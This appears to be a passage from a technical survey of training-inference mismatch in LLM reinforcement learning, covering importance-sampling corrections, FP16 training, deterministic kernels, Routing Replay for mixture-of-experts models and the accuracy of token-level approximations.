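Extreme disagreements do more damage. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the probability the training program assigns to the token. If both programs assign a token a probability of 99%, the derivative is 0.01. If the sampling program assigns it a probability near 1 and the training program assigns it a probability near 0, the derivative is close to 1, so the token's effect on its logit is about a hundred times as large.

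Popular frameworks use the training program to compute both the new and the old probabilities in GRPO's ratio. The ratio therefore equals 1 at the first update, even when the sampling program assigned different probabilities, so it does not correct the disagreement between the two programs.

### Where the difference comes from

Computers store these numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so a sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that adding the same eight numbers in different orders produced 102 different sums.

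A language model computes each probability through a long chain of such sums. The small GPU programs that carry them out, called kernels, add in whichever order is fastest for the amount of work at hand. A kernel can compute each sum on one processor core when it handles many requests at once, but when it handles few, it splits each sum among several cores and adds up the parts. A response's probabilities can therefore depend on how many other responses the program is generating at the same time.

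Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, and had it always pick the most probable token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The lab found that the main cause was varying batch size. The kernels give identical results for identical batches, which counts against the common explanation that the differences arise because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order.

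The sampling and training programs differ in more than batch size. The sampling program computes one new token at a time, while the training program processes the finished response in parallel. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list further causes of disagreement, including the number of GPUs that share a layer, operations that only one program merges, and different GPU models. In *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later talk, the largest gap within a response grew as the two programs differed more in how they divided the model among GPUs.

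Low precision enlarges each rounding error, and most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The same error also distorts the ratio more for some tokens than for others. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the mismatch acts as a shift in a token's log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and that the size of this shift varies far less with the token's probability than the ratio does. A shift of 0.1 raises a probability of 0.99 to about 0.991, a ratio of 1.001, but raises a probability of 0.01 to about 0.011, a ratio of 1.10. Rare tokens, such as the "Wait" and "However" that MiniMax wanted to protect, therefore get the most distorted ratios.

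In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny error can also change which experts process a token. Suppose the model uses the eight highest-scoring experts, and the eighth and ninth score 0.1203 and 0.1201. Neighbouring BF16 numbers of that size are about 0.0005 apart, so rounding can swap the two experts and cause the same kind of jump in probability as when experts switch after an update. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Ant Group, measured larger gaps between the sampling and training programs in two mixture-of-experts models than in an ordinary model. The gaps spread more widely at later positions in a response, grew during training, and soon led to crashes even when the models learned only from fresh samples.

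### Truncated importance sampling

Yao and colleagues first tried to repair the sampling program. They patched vLLM to return the probabilities it had actually used for sampling and to compute its output layer in 32-bit precision. This helped, but a gap remained. They then corrected the update instead, with one more importance ratio per token:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\,\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t};\,\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

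Both probabilities use the old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so $w_t$ measures only the difference between the programs. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies the token's usual GRPO or PPO gradient by $\min(w_t, C)$, where $C$ is a cap. In the example with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50, the weights are 0.5/0.52 for A and 0.5/0.48 for B, which bring the average update to the third logit back to exactly 0. A token with almost no probability in the training program gets a weight near 0, which cancels its oversized update.

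The cap brings back a little bias to limit noise. Without it, very large ratios amplified gradient noise and could crash training, according to the talk by Yao and colleagues. They also tried putting the sampling program's probability directly into PPO's ratio, but clipping can then drop tokens before the policy has changed. In their comparison on grade-school maths, only TIS worked consistently.

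TIS improved the training of Qwen2.5-32B on competition maths. On grade-school problems, the mismatch between the sampling and training programs may have been negligible for that model. TIS did not always help a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a smaller mismatch, but it did no harm.

Yao and colleagues then deliberately made the mismatch worse. Sampling took about 70% of the training time in their large runs, so they sped it up with 8-bit numbers, which are much coarser than 16-bit ones. Performance fell, but with TIS it matched 16-bit sampling with TIS and exceeded 16-bit sampling without it. TIS corrects only for the disagreement between the programs, so this is good evidence that the disagreement caused the drop, though the evidence concerns performance more than collapse.

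### Four failed runs

The clearest early case of collapse on fresh samples came from ByteDance in September 2025. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools. Each step used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts. Some runs made a single update on all 1,024, and others made four updates on batches of 256. All four reported runs learned steadily for a while before the gradients suddenly exploded and the models collapsed, and the usual remedies did not help.

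In the runs with a single update, all of GRPO's token ratios were 1, so the Qwen team's account cannot explain these failures, even if it is right about others. The failures alone do not show that the mismatch was the cause, since an unsuitable learning rate or another fault could also make gradients explode. The team has since revised its post to limit its claims to the runs that support them, and corrected several derivations.

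Liu, Li and colleagues concluded that a weight for each token is not enough because, like any token ratio, it leaves the prefixes uncorrected. Their method, masked importance sampling (MIS), uses the full ratio of the response, $W = w_1 w_2\cdots w_T$, and discards any response whose ratio exceeds a limit. Like the Qwen team, they favour a ratio for the whole response, but their reason does not depend on how rewards are assigned, because the prefix error would exist even if a verifier scored each token separately.

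### Truncating or masking, by token or by response

Truncation limits a large weight to the cap, while masking sets it to zero. Either can apply to a token or to a response. Suppose a response has four tokens with weights of 1.1, 0.9, 3 and 1, so that $W$ = 2.97, and the cap $C$ is 2:

| Rule | Weight | Result for the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate each token | $\min(w_t, C)$ | 1.1, 0.9, 2, 1 |
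| Mask each token | $w_t$ if $w_t \le C$, otherwise 0 | 1.1, 0.9, 0, 1 |
| Truncate the response | $\min(W, C)$ | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Mask the response | $W$ if $W \le C$, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, part of the documentation of a widely used training framework, Li (2025) recommends truncating a response's ratio when the mismatch is moderate, so that every response still contributes. Li recommends masking responses when the mismatch is severe and the largest ratios tend to come from garbage. Ant Group's method, IcePop, masks individual tokens whose ratios are too low or too high.

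The effect of a fixed cap depends on the token's probability. If the sampling program gave a token a probability above 0.5, its weight can't exceed 2, so a cap of 2 has no effect on it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* limits the shift in log-odds instead. A limit that allows a ratio of about 2 for a very rare token allows only about 1.05 for a token with probability 0.9. On three mixture-of-experts models, this rule gave the highest average score across five benchmarks among the methods tested.

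Ratios for whole responses are difficult to cap because they depend on length. Li gives the example of tokens that each have a ratio of 1.1. Ten of them give a response a ratio of about 2.6, and a hundred give about 13,780. A cap of 3 keeps the short response and discards the long one, although the two programs' probabilities differ by the same factor on every token. Training would then favour short reasoning merely because it is short. A mask based on the geometric mean, $W^{1/T}$, avoids this because the mean is 1.1 for both responses. Li's typical limits for it are very tight, from 0.999 to 1.001.

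The names of these options can mislead. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, from the documentation of another framework, Swift, defines the sequence-level ratio as the geometric mean of the token ratios and sets the default limit at 2. A response exceeds that limit only if its tokens are, on average, more than twice as probable in the training program as in the sampling program. A mask with this limit will hardly ever remove anything, but the same limit applied to the full product of the ratios could remove many long responses.

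### Finer numbers

In October 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much simpler change, which was to replace BF16 with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits per number, but FP16 uses 10 of them for the digits, compared with 7 in BF16. The next number after 1 is about 1.00098 in FP16, so the spacing is eight times as fine. However, FP16 covers a smaller range. It cannot represent numbers above about 66,000 and loses accuracy below about 0.00006. Programs usually avoid the lower limit by multiplying the gradients by a large factor during the computation and dividing by it afterwards.

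The team compared the two programs on finished responses and found that the logarithm of the response ratio was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. If that logarithm is 2.4 for a long response in BF16, the response gets a weight of 11. In FP16 the logarithm would be about 0.1 and the weight 1.1, so the exact whole-response correction is no longer too noisy to use.

To test how this affects training, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should bring training accuracy on these problems close to 100%. They used two frameworks, VeRL and Oat, and made four updates per round of sampling.

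In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in VeRL and 84% in Oat and then collapsed. TIS with token weights delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. GSPO stayed stable longer than TIS, although it doesn't use the sampling program's probabilities, but in VeRL its gradients eventually stopped being valid numbers. Masking whole responses by their full ratio was the only correction that prevented collapse, but it learned slowly, reaching 95% on the training problems and 34% on AIME 2024. Training in FP16 reached 99% and 39%. In FP16, all the algorithms tested performed almost equally well, including GRPO with its token ratios.

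In that last result, training with the same whole-response rewards and token-level updates failed in one number format and worked in another. This bears on the dispute over units because it shows that neither the rewards nor the updates are enough to cause collapse, at least on a small model with responses limited to 8,000 tokens.

The smaller gap between the sampling and training programs is a more plausible explanation for FP16's benefit than its more precise gradient computation. When Qi and colleagues kept training in BF16 and ran only the sampling program in 32-bit precision, training became fully stable, although sampling took nearly three times as long. Better responses are also an unlikely explanation, because higher precision had not made the sampled answers noticeably more accurate in a separate comparison.

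FP16 also helped with other models. A three-billion-parameter model derived from Llama became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the mixture-of-experts model from the GSPO experiments, FP16 was more stable with all three algorithms tried. Qi and colleagues accept that FP16's narrow range may cause trouble in extremely large models.

They also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse, which makes it a useful warning sign but doesn't show that the mismatch causes the collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the size of the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, and that smaller updates suppress it. A run that is going wrong for another reason might therefore also develop a large mismatch.

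### Identical arithmetic

Thinking Machines Lab removed the mismatch between the sampling and training programs entirely. It wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests they handle, and then made the training program's arithmetic match the sampling program's bit for bit. It trained one model on maths problems in three ways. Without any correction, the reward collapsed around step 318, at the same time as the difference between the programs spiked. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also with identical arithmetic, which kept the difference at exactly zero. The lab ran each version only once, but the comparison supports the mismatch as a cause of collapse more directly than the change of number format does. Researchers built a dedicated zero-mismatch experiment in 2026.

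Such kernels are slower. Generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the lab's improved version and 26 with ordinary vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another sampling program, adopted the approach within weeks. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the vLLM and TorchTitan teams matched every operation of their sampling and training programs for Qwen3 1.7B. On grade-school maths, the matched run reached a higher reward in fewer steps than the run with different kernels, but it was 2.4 times slower.

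The two programs can agree without high-precision numbers. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) used a coarse 8-bit format for both sampling and training. When only the sampling program used 8 bits, the gap between the programs grew with the size of the mixture-of-experts model. Using 8 bits in both removed the part of the gap caused by the coarser numbers, and training became faster and more stable. This is consistent with the results of Qi and colleagues if disagreement between the programs, rather than rounding itself, harms training.

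### DeepSeek-V3.2 and wider adoption

Developers adopted corrections faster than they made the two programs' arithmetic identical, because corrections need only a few lines of code. By late August 2025, VeRL, OpenRLHF and several other frameworks had added TIS. VeRL added masking by the geometric mean in October. The makers of GLM 5 and ERNIE-4.5-VL, two large Chinese models, used IcePop.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, keeps GRPO's token ratios and clipping but leaves out some responses entirely. For response $i$, it multiplies the policy term by

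$$M_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_i<0 \text{ and } \dfrac{1}{|y_i|}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}>\delta\\[2ex]1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{sample}}$ is the probability that the sampling program returned when it wrote the response, and $\delta$ is a threshold. The sum therefore covers both staleness and the disagreement between the programs. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05 and every token has become 6% less probable. The average logarithm is about 0.062, which is above the threshold, so DeepSeek would drop the response only if its advantage is negative. DeepSeek always keeps a response that has become more probable.

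The condition on the advantage resembles SAPO's stronger dampening of penalties. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, but wrong responses far from its current behaviour can mislead it. The company reports that some otherwise unstable runs became more stable, but gives no figures for the mask alone.

Two further measures in *DeepSeek-V3.2* reduce the disagreement itself. First, the training program reuses the experts that the sampling program chose for each token. DeepSeek calls this method, which is similar to Routing Replay, crucial for stability and has used it since the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Second, DeepSeek records which tokens top-p sampling excluded as least probable at each step, and excludes them in training too. Otherwise the two programs would disagree even with perfect arithmetic. If the excluded tokens had a total probability of 5%, the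 sampling program would divide the probabilities of the rest by 0.95. A training program that still counted the whole vocabulary would not, so every sampled token would have a ratio of 0.95. After 100 such tokens, the response ratio would be 0.006.

The team behind *P1-VL* (2026), a model for physics problems with images, also masks whole responses by the geometric mean.

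## December 2025: the token-level objective as an approximation

In July 2025, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team called GRPO's token-level objective "ill-posed" and replaced its token ratios with one ratio per response. In December, the team's *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) justified token-level objectives by deriving the token-level update as an approximation to the exact whole-response update. The approximation is valid when the current policy is close to the sampling policy, and exact when the two are identical. By this argument, problems arise when the policies move apart, not from using one score per response.

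### From a product to a sum

Weighting each old response by its full importance ratio gives the expected reward of the current policy:

$$J_{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\big[\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T\,R(y)\big]$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy, as the training program computes it, divided by the probability with which the sampling program drew it. Write each ratio as $1+d_t$, so that $d_t$ is the relative change in the token's probability. For three tokens the product is

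$$(1+d_1)(1+d_2)(1+d_3)=1+d_1+d_2+d_3+d_1d_2+d_1d_3+d_2d_3+d_1d_2d_3$$

If every $d$ is 0.01, the first four terms add up to 1.03 and the other four to only 0.0003. A first-order approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more of the $d$'s. For a response of any length, this leaves

$$\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_T\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t$$

The constant 1 has no gradient, and $d_t$ has the same gradient as $\rho_t$. The gradient of the approximate objective is therefore

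$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{token}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sample}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

This is REINFORCE with one importance ratio per token. GRPO's gradient has the same form, apart from clipping and the divisions by length and standard deviation. The exact gradient has the full product of ratios in place of $\rho_t$ in every term, so the approximation keeps each token's own ratio and drops the others. As with any token ratio, the prefixes still come from the sampling policy. Hu and colleagues point out that the value of what follows also comes from that policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the result as an unbiased gradient of a different objective.

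Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the substitute objective to 2002 work by Kakade and Langford and note that its gradient matches that of the true objective when the two policies are identical.

How good the approximation is depends on the length of the response. Suppose every token has become 0.1% more probable, so that $d$ = 0.001 throughout:

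| Tokens in the response | Full product | 1 plus the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | about 21,900 | 11 |

Each dropped term is tiny, but there are many of them. A response of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs, and each pair adds 0.000001 to the product, about 0.5 in total. A response of 10,000 tokens contains about 50 million pairs, which add about 50, and groups of three or more tokens add thousands.

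### Two reasons why a ratio differs from 1

Zheng and colleagues split each token ratio into a factor for training-inference mismatch and a factor for staleness. Leaving out the prompt and prefix for brevity,

$$\rho_t=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t;\theta_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

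Suppose the sampling program drew a token with probability 0.50, and the training program computes its probability as 0.48 from the same weights and 0.54 after some updates. The mismatch factor is 0.96, the staleness factor is 1.125, and their product is 1.08.

The approximation needs both factors to stay near 1, and several existing remedies help keep them there. Matching the arithmetic of the two programs does this for the first factor, and clipping does it for the second. In a mixture-of-experts model, switching experts can make either factor jump.

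### Routing Replay in two forms

Routing Replay removes these jumps by making the training program use recorded experts instead of choosing its own. Its two forms differ in where the record comes from. A typical training loop processes each response at least three times: the sampling program generates it, then the training program recomputes its probabilities with the old weights and processes it again at each update.

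Vanilla Routing Replay, or R2, which the Qwen team had used with GRPO before July, records the experts during the recomputation and reuses them at the updates. This steadies the staleness factor but does not remove differences between the experts used by the two programs. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Rollout Routing Replay, or R3 ("rollout" means sampling). R3 records the experts while the sampling program generates the response and reuses them in both the recomputation and the updates, so it steadies both factors. DeepSeek's reuse of the sampling program's experts is the same idea.

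Both forms fix which experts are used but not how much each contributes. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token, and the sampling program scores the three best at 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00, so it picks the first two. The training program, with slightly different rounding, scores them at 2.00, 1.00 and 1.01 and would pick the first and third. R3 makes the training program use the first and second, but the training program still computes their weights from its own scores of 2.00 and 1.00, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. Because the weights depend on these scores, the router still learns.

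Ma and colleagues measured how often such flips happen. They used one program to generate Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to 2,048 maths problems, then ran the answers, about 20 million tokens, through the other program with the same weights. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of the tokens passed through a different expert in at least one layer. R3 halved the average divergence between the programs, bringing it nearly to the level of an ordinary model. In a separate measurement, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for 254 tokens per million without R3 and 6 per million with it. R3 slowed training by about 3%. The two programs still don't agree exactly because, as Yang and colleagues note, the inputs to each layer and the experts' scores can differ.

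Replay is harder when developers change the weights while a response is still in progress. Before continuing, the sampling program usually reprocesses the first part with the new weights, which may route it through different experts. If they differ, the first part used one set of experts when it was generated and another when it served as context for the rest, and a single training pass can reproduce only one of them. Ma and colleagues suggest training on the two parts separately, making the sampling program reuse the old experts when it reprocesses the first part, or skipping the reprocessing and keeping the old intermediate results. Each option has a drawback, whether more computation, more complicated software, or possibly worse text.

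### What replay does to the gradient

Replay brings the ratios closer to 1, but it also changes the policy that training optimises. The update improves a model with fixed experts, whereas the model will choose its own experts when it next writes a response. At the first update after sampling, the weights have not changed, so R2 replays the experts that the training program would have chosen anyway and adds no bias. R3 changes the policy even at this first update wherever the two programs choose different experts. From the second update on, both R2 and R3 change the policy.

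Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, worked out the effect on individual experts. If the current router would choose an expert missing from the record, the token does not train that expert and instead trains one the router no longer chooses. More samples do not remove this error, so it is a bias. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PR2*, showed that its possible size depends on how far the current routing has moved from the record. At the end of a training run with two updates per round, the recorded and current experts in a layer matched completely in 88.8% of cases with R2 and in 76.9% without it.

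Ma and colleagues nevertheless got large gains from R3. They trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B for up to 180 steps. The table gives the best average score on four maths benchmarks, in percent, and the step at which a run collapsed, if it did:

| Model and updates per round | GRPO | GRPO with TIS | GSPO | GRPO with R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1 update | 62.2, step 60 | 66.2, step 105 | not compared | 71.8 |
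| Base, 1 update | 61.7, step 105 | 69.2 | not compared | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 updates | 48.8, step 120 | not compared | 66.8 | 68.1 |

Since R3 changes only which experts are used, these runs are good evidence that disagreement about experts contributed to the collapses. GRPO collapsed at step 60 on the fine-tuned model with one update per round, and afterward more than 10% of tokens had probabilities that differed by more than a factor of two between the programs. With R3, the share stayed below 0.01%. A run with a frozen router still collapsed around step 120, so changes to the router's weights are not enough to explain the failures.

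The results are also evidence against the claim from July that GSPO makes replay unnecessary. On a third version of the model, fine-tuned on long reasoning and trained with four updates per round, GSPO collapsed at step 90, while GRPO with R3 stayed stable for all 180 steps.

### MiniRL

To test the approximation, Zheng and colleagues used an algorithm that stays as close to it as possible. They call it MiniRL:

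$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}M_t\,\text{sg}(\rho_t)\,A\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The advantage $A$ is the reward minus the group mean. MiniRL does not divide by the standard deviation or by the length. The weight $\rho_t$ includes both mismatch and staleness, and is capped at 5 to limit noise. The clipping term $M_t$ is 0 if the advantage is positive and the staleness factor is above 1.27, or if the advantage is negative and the staleness factor is below 0.8. Otherwise it is 1.

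Clipping depends only on staleness, so unlike clipping based on the combined ratio, which Yao and colleagues had tried, it does not drop tokens before the policy has changed. For example, a token with a mismatch factor of 1.5 starts with a weight of 1.5, whether its advantage is positive or negative.

The main experiments used a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The sampling program ran in 8-bit precision and the training program in 16-bit, which deliberately made the test harsher by enlarging the mismatch. The training set had 4,096 maths problems. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long and received a reward of 1 or 0. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 to each of 64 problems. The team measured accuracy on 90 competition problems, with 32 responses to each. Each update took five to six GPU hours, and the experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total.

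### Fresh samples

The first experiments made one update per round of sampling. The staleness factor was then always 1, and clipping and R2 had no effect. The ratio corrected only for the mismatch between the two programs. Zheng and colleagues compared MiniRL with a version that divides by response length and one that leaves out the correction, each with and without R3:

| Update | Without R3 | With R3 |
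|---|---|---|
| MiniRL | Stable, best score | No gain |
| MiniRL, divided by length | Stable, lower score | Lower still |
| MiniRL without the correction | Quick collapse, with a sharp fall in entropy | Quick collapse |

The middle row shows that a biased objective does not have to end in collapse. Dividing by length biases the gradient away from the exact one, and it lowered accuracy here, but the run stayed stable.

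Zheng and colleagues explain the collapse in the bottom row by saying that the ratio is an inherent part of the approximation, so an update without it is no longer valid. The expansion does not quite show this. The logarithm of $1+d$ also equals $d$ to first order, so 1 plus the sum of the logarithms of the ratios is also a first-order approximation of the product. The gradient of that sum is the update without the ratio. For policies that are close enough, the two updates are equally justified.

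They differ when the policies are further apart. If a token does not affect the reward, the ratio makes its average update at any given prefix exactly zero, however much the two programs disagree. Without the ratio, such tokens can drift, as in the earlier example where one program computes 0.52 and the other 0.50. With 8-bit sampling, the two programs probably differ by much more than that on some tokens. The bottom row therefore fits the explanation Yao and colleagues gave in August at least as well as it fits the new derivation.

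### The dispute over R3

In Ma and colleagues' runs with fresh samples, R3 without correction of the ratios was stable and had the highest scores. In the Qwen team's runs, R3 without the correction collapsed, and adding R3 to the correction brought no gain. Zheng and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference: Ma and colleagues trained for at most 180 steps, and they sampled in 16-bit precision, which leaves less mismatch once sampling and training use the same experts.

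A later experiment supports the second reason. Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 8-bit sampling and 16-bit training. They varied the number of updates made on each 2,048 responses, and also tested a system that samples and trains in parallel. The table averages the best scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, in percent:

| Method | 1 update | 16 updates | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
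| GRPO | 71.5 | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| GRPO with R3 | 70.2 | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| GRPO with TIS | 75.7 | 66.8 | 59.9 |
| GRPO with TIS and Router Drift Control | 75.5 | 72.1 | 65.4 |

On fresh samples, correcting the ratios helped but R3 did not, which agrees with the Qwen team's results. Router Drift Control, Jin and colleagues' own method, lets the training program choose its experts freely but discards the 8% of responses whose use of experts differs most between the two programs. On these two benchmarks, it outperformed TIS alone only with old samples. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it also outperformed TIS alone with fresh samples, scoring 73.9% against 66.1%.

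The lack of a gain from R3 is awkward for the theory, because R3 reduced the divergence between the two programs in the Qwen team's runs and so should have made the approximation more accurate. Zheng and colleagues attribute the missing gain to the bias that R3 adds. This is plausible, but it means that the theory can explain either a gain from replay or the lack of one. Measuring the two errors in the gradient directly would be a stronger test.

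### Reused samples

The team then sampled 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 responses at a time and made two, four or eight updates of 1,024 responses each. With two or four updates, a run that left out either clipping or Routing Replay collapsed early and reached a lower peak. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on old samples requires both.

Which form of replay worked better depended on the number of updates per round. R2 beat R3 with two updates, but with four and eight, R3 was better and R2 could not keep training stable. The team hypothesizes that this difference comes from the methods' biases. R2 does not alter the policy being optimized in the first update of each round, while R3 alters it in every update. With two updates, R2 has this advantage in half of them. With eight, it has the advantage in only one, and R3's more complete control of the ratios may matter more.

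Other experiments suggest that training does not always need both clipping and replay. In Jin and colleagues' parallel system, GRPO with clipping and TIS avoided collapse without replay. CISPO, which caps ratios but never drops a token, did slightly better than GSPO in Khatri and colleagues' large comparison. Zheng and colleagues warn that CISPO may be unstable because it never drops a token, but they base the warning on MiniRL without clipping and did not test CISPO.

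They did not run GSPO either, so the December paper does not say whether the whole-response ratio from July would have done better or worse. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks, in percent:

| Updates per round | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with R2 | GRPO with predicted experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 |
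| 4 | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| 8 | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 |

Neither token ratios nor GSPO's whole-response ratios win consistently once replay has removed the jumps between experts. With the experts fixed, token ratios beat GSPO in two of the three settings. But when Yang and colleagues used R3 with both methods, GSPO scored higher on AIME 2024, with 34.0% against 31.8% when the sampling program received new weights often and 33.1% against 29.6% when it received them rarely.

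The last column shows PR2, Dong and colleagues' own method. A small added network predicts which experts the router will prefer after the coming updates, and the model uses and records those experts while it writes the response. The gain of 8 to 13 points over R2 suggests that outdated records do real harm, although the margin was only 1 to 3 points on a second model and less than 1 on a third.

Developers have not settled on replay as a standard setting. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training framework, describes R3 as a setting to choose for each training recipe. Several of its recipes for mixture-of-experts models use R3, but its reference run for GLM-5.2 does not.

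In the Qwen team's experiments, stable runs reached similar peak scores whether they used fresh or reused samples. The starting point also made little difference in a test on a smaller model. The team fine-tuned three versions of it, each on responses from a different stronger model, and then trained them with MiniRL and R2. All three ended at about the same level. For these models, the choice of method seems to have mattered mainly because it affected whether training stayed stable.

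### How close is close enough?

The derivation assumes that the two policies are close, with each $d_t$ small, but gives no threshold. Small changes per token are not enough for a long response, because the accumulated change over the whole response must also be small. In the example with $d$ = 0.001, the approximation is good at 100 tokens but useless at 10,000. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) later bounded the error in terms of the accumulated change.

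The example is also a bad case because all its changes are in the same direction. If each token is equally likely to have become 0.1% more or less probable, the changes largely cancel. Over 10,000 tokens, the product and the sum are then typically both within about 10% of 1 and nearly equal. Changes tend to cancel like this when the sampling policy draws the tokens, because the expected ratio at each position is exactly 1.

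Real changes are often larger than 0.1%, however. Gao and colleagues had found that the variance of the log-ratios within a response was usually below 0.02. Even if the variance were only a hundredth of that, and the tokens were independent, the full ratio of a 10,000-token response would often differ from 1 by a factor of three or more. The dropped terms would then not be negligible for a single response, yet models do train successfully on responses this long.

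One reason may be that the condition is stricter than necessary. An update averages over many responses, and the omitted ratios average 1. They change the direction of the average gradient only insofar as they are related to the reward or to the token's own gradient. The weight on an individual response can therefore be badly wrong while the average update is still nearly right. The size of the remaining error depends on the model and the task. The Qwen team's experiments cannot show how it depends on length, because all the main comparisons used the same limit of 32,768 tokens and the team tracked the divergence between the two programs as an average per token, which can stay constant while the accumulated difference grows with length.

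## December 2025 to October 2026: how the error grows with length, and what corrects it

The Qwen team's derivation shows that the token-level update is accurate when the two policies are close, but not how fast the error grows with response length. From December 2025, several teams derived upper bounds on this error and proposed corrections. At the lengths reasoning models use, the bounds are too loose to guarantee that an update helps. The corrections with the best theoretical support tend to lead to worse training results than rougher ones.

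### What a token ratio leaves out

A token's ratio corrects only the choice of that token. The tokens before and after it still come from the sampling policy, and either group can bias the update.

In a simple example, each response has two tokens. If the first is B, the reward is 0.5 whatever follows. If the first is A, the reward is 1 when the second is also A, and 0 otherwise. The sampling policy started with A half of the time and then produced a second A with probability 0.2. For the current policy, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. After B, the two policies behave identically. Under the current policy, the expected reward is 0.8 after starting with A and 0.5 after starting with B, so training should make A more probable as the first token. Under the sampling policy, the expected reward after starting with A was only 0.2.

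The table shows the average update to the logit of A at each position when the sampling policy wrote the responses, without a baseline or clipping:

| Weight on a token's update | First token | Second token, after an A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, for comparison | 0.027 | 0.144 |
| The token's own ratio (GRPO) | −0.027 | 0.080 |
| Geometric mean of all ratios (GSPO) | −0.074 | 0.054 |
| Product of the ratios up to that token (prefix ratio) | −0.027 | 0.144 |
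| Product of all ratios in the response | 0.027 | 0.144 |

With token ratios, the first token moves in the wrong direction because the rewards reflect how the sampling policy finished its responses. The second token moves too little because the current policy reaches that point 1.8 times as often as the sampling policy did. Only the full product of the token ratios gets both updates right. A jump from 0.2 to 0.8 would be extreme for a single token, but many small changes in a long response can add up to a change that large.

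*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) proves with another two-token example that the prefix error has no upper limit. Suppose the sampling policy starts half of its responses with token c, the current policy starts one in a million of its responses with c, and both always follow c with h. The ratio for h is 1, so h keeps its full weight even though the current policy almost never generates the c that precedes it.

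The full product pays for its accuracy in noise. The next table returns to the earlier example of 1,000 independent token ratios with a variance of 0.02 each:

| Ratio | Variance at token 100 | At token 500 | At token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token's own ratio | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Geometric mean of all ratios | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
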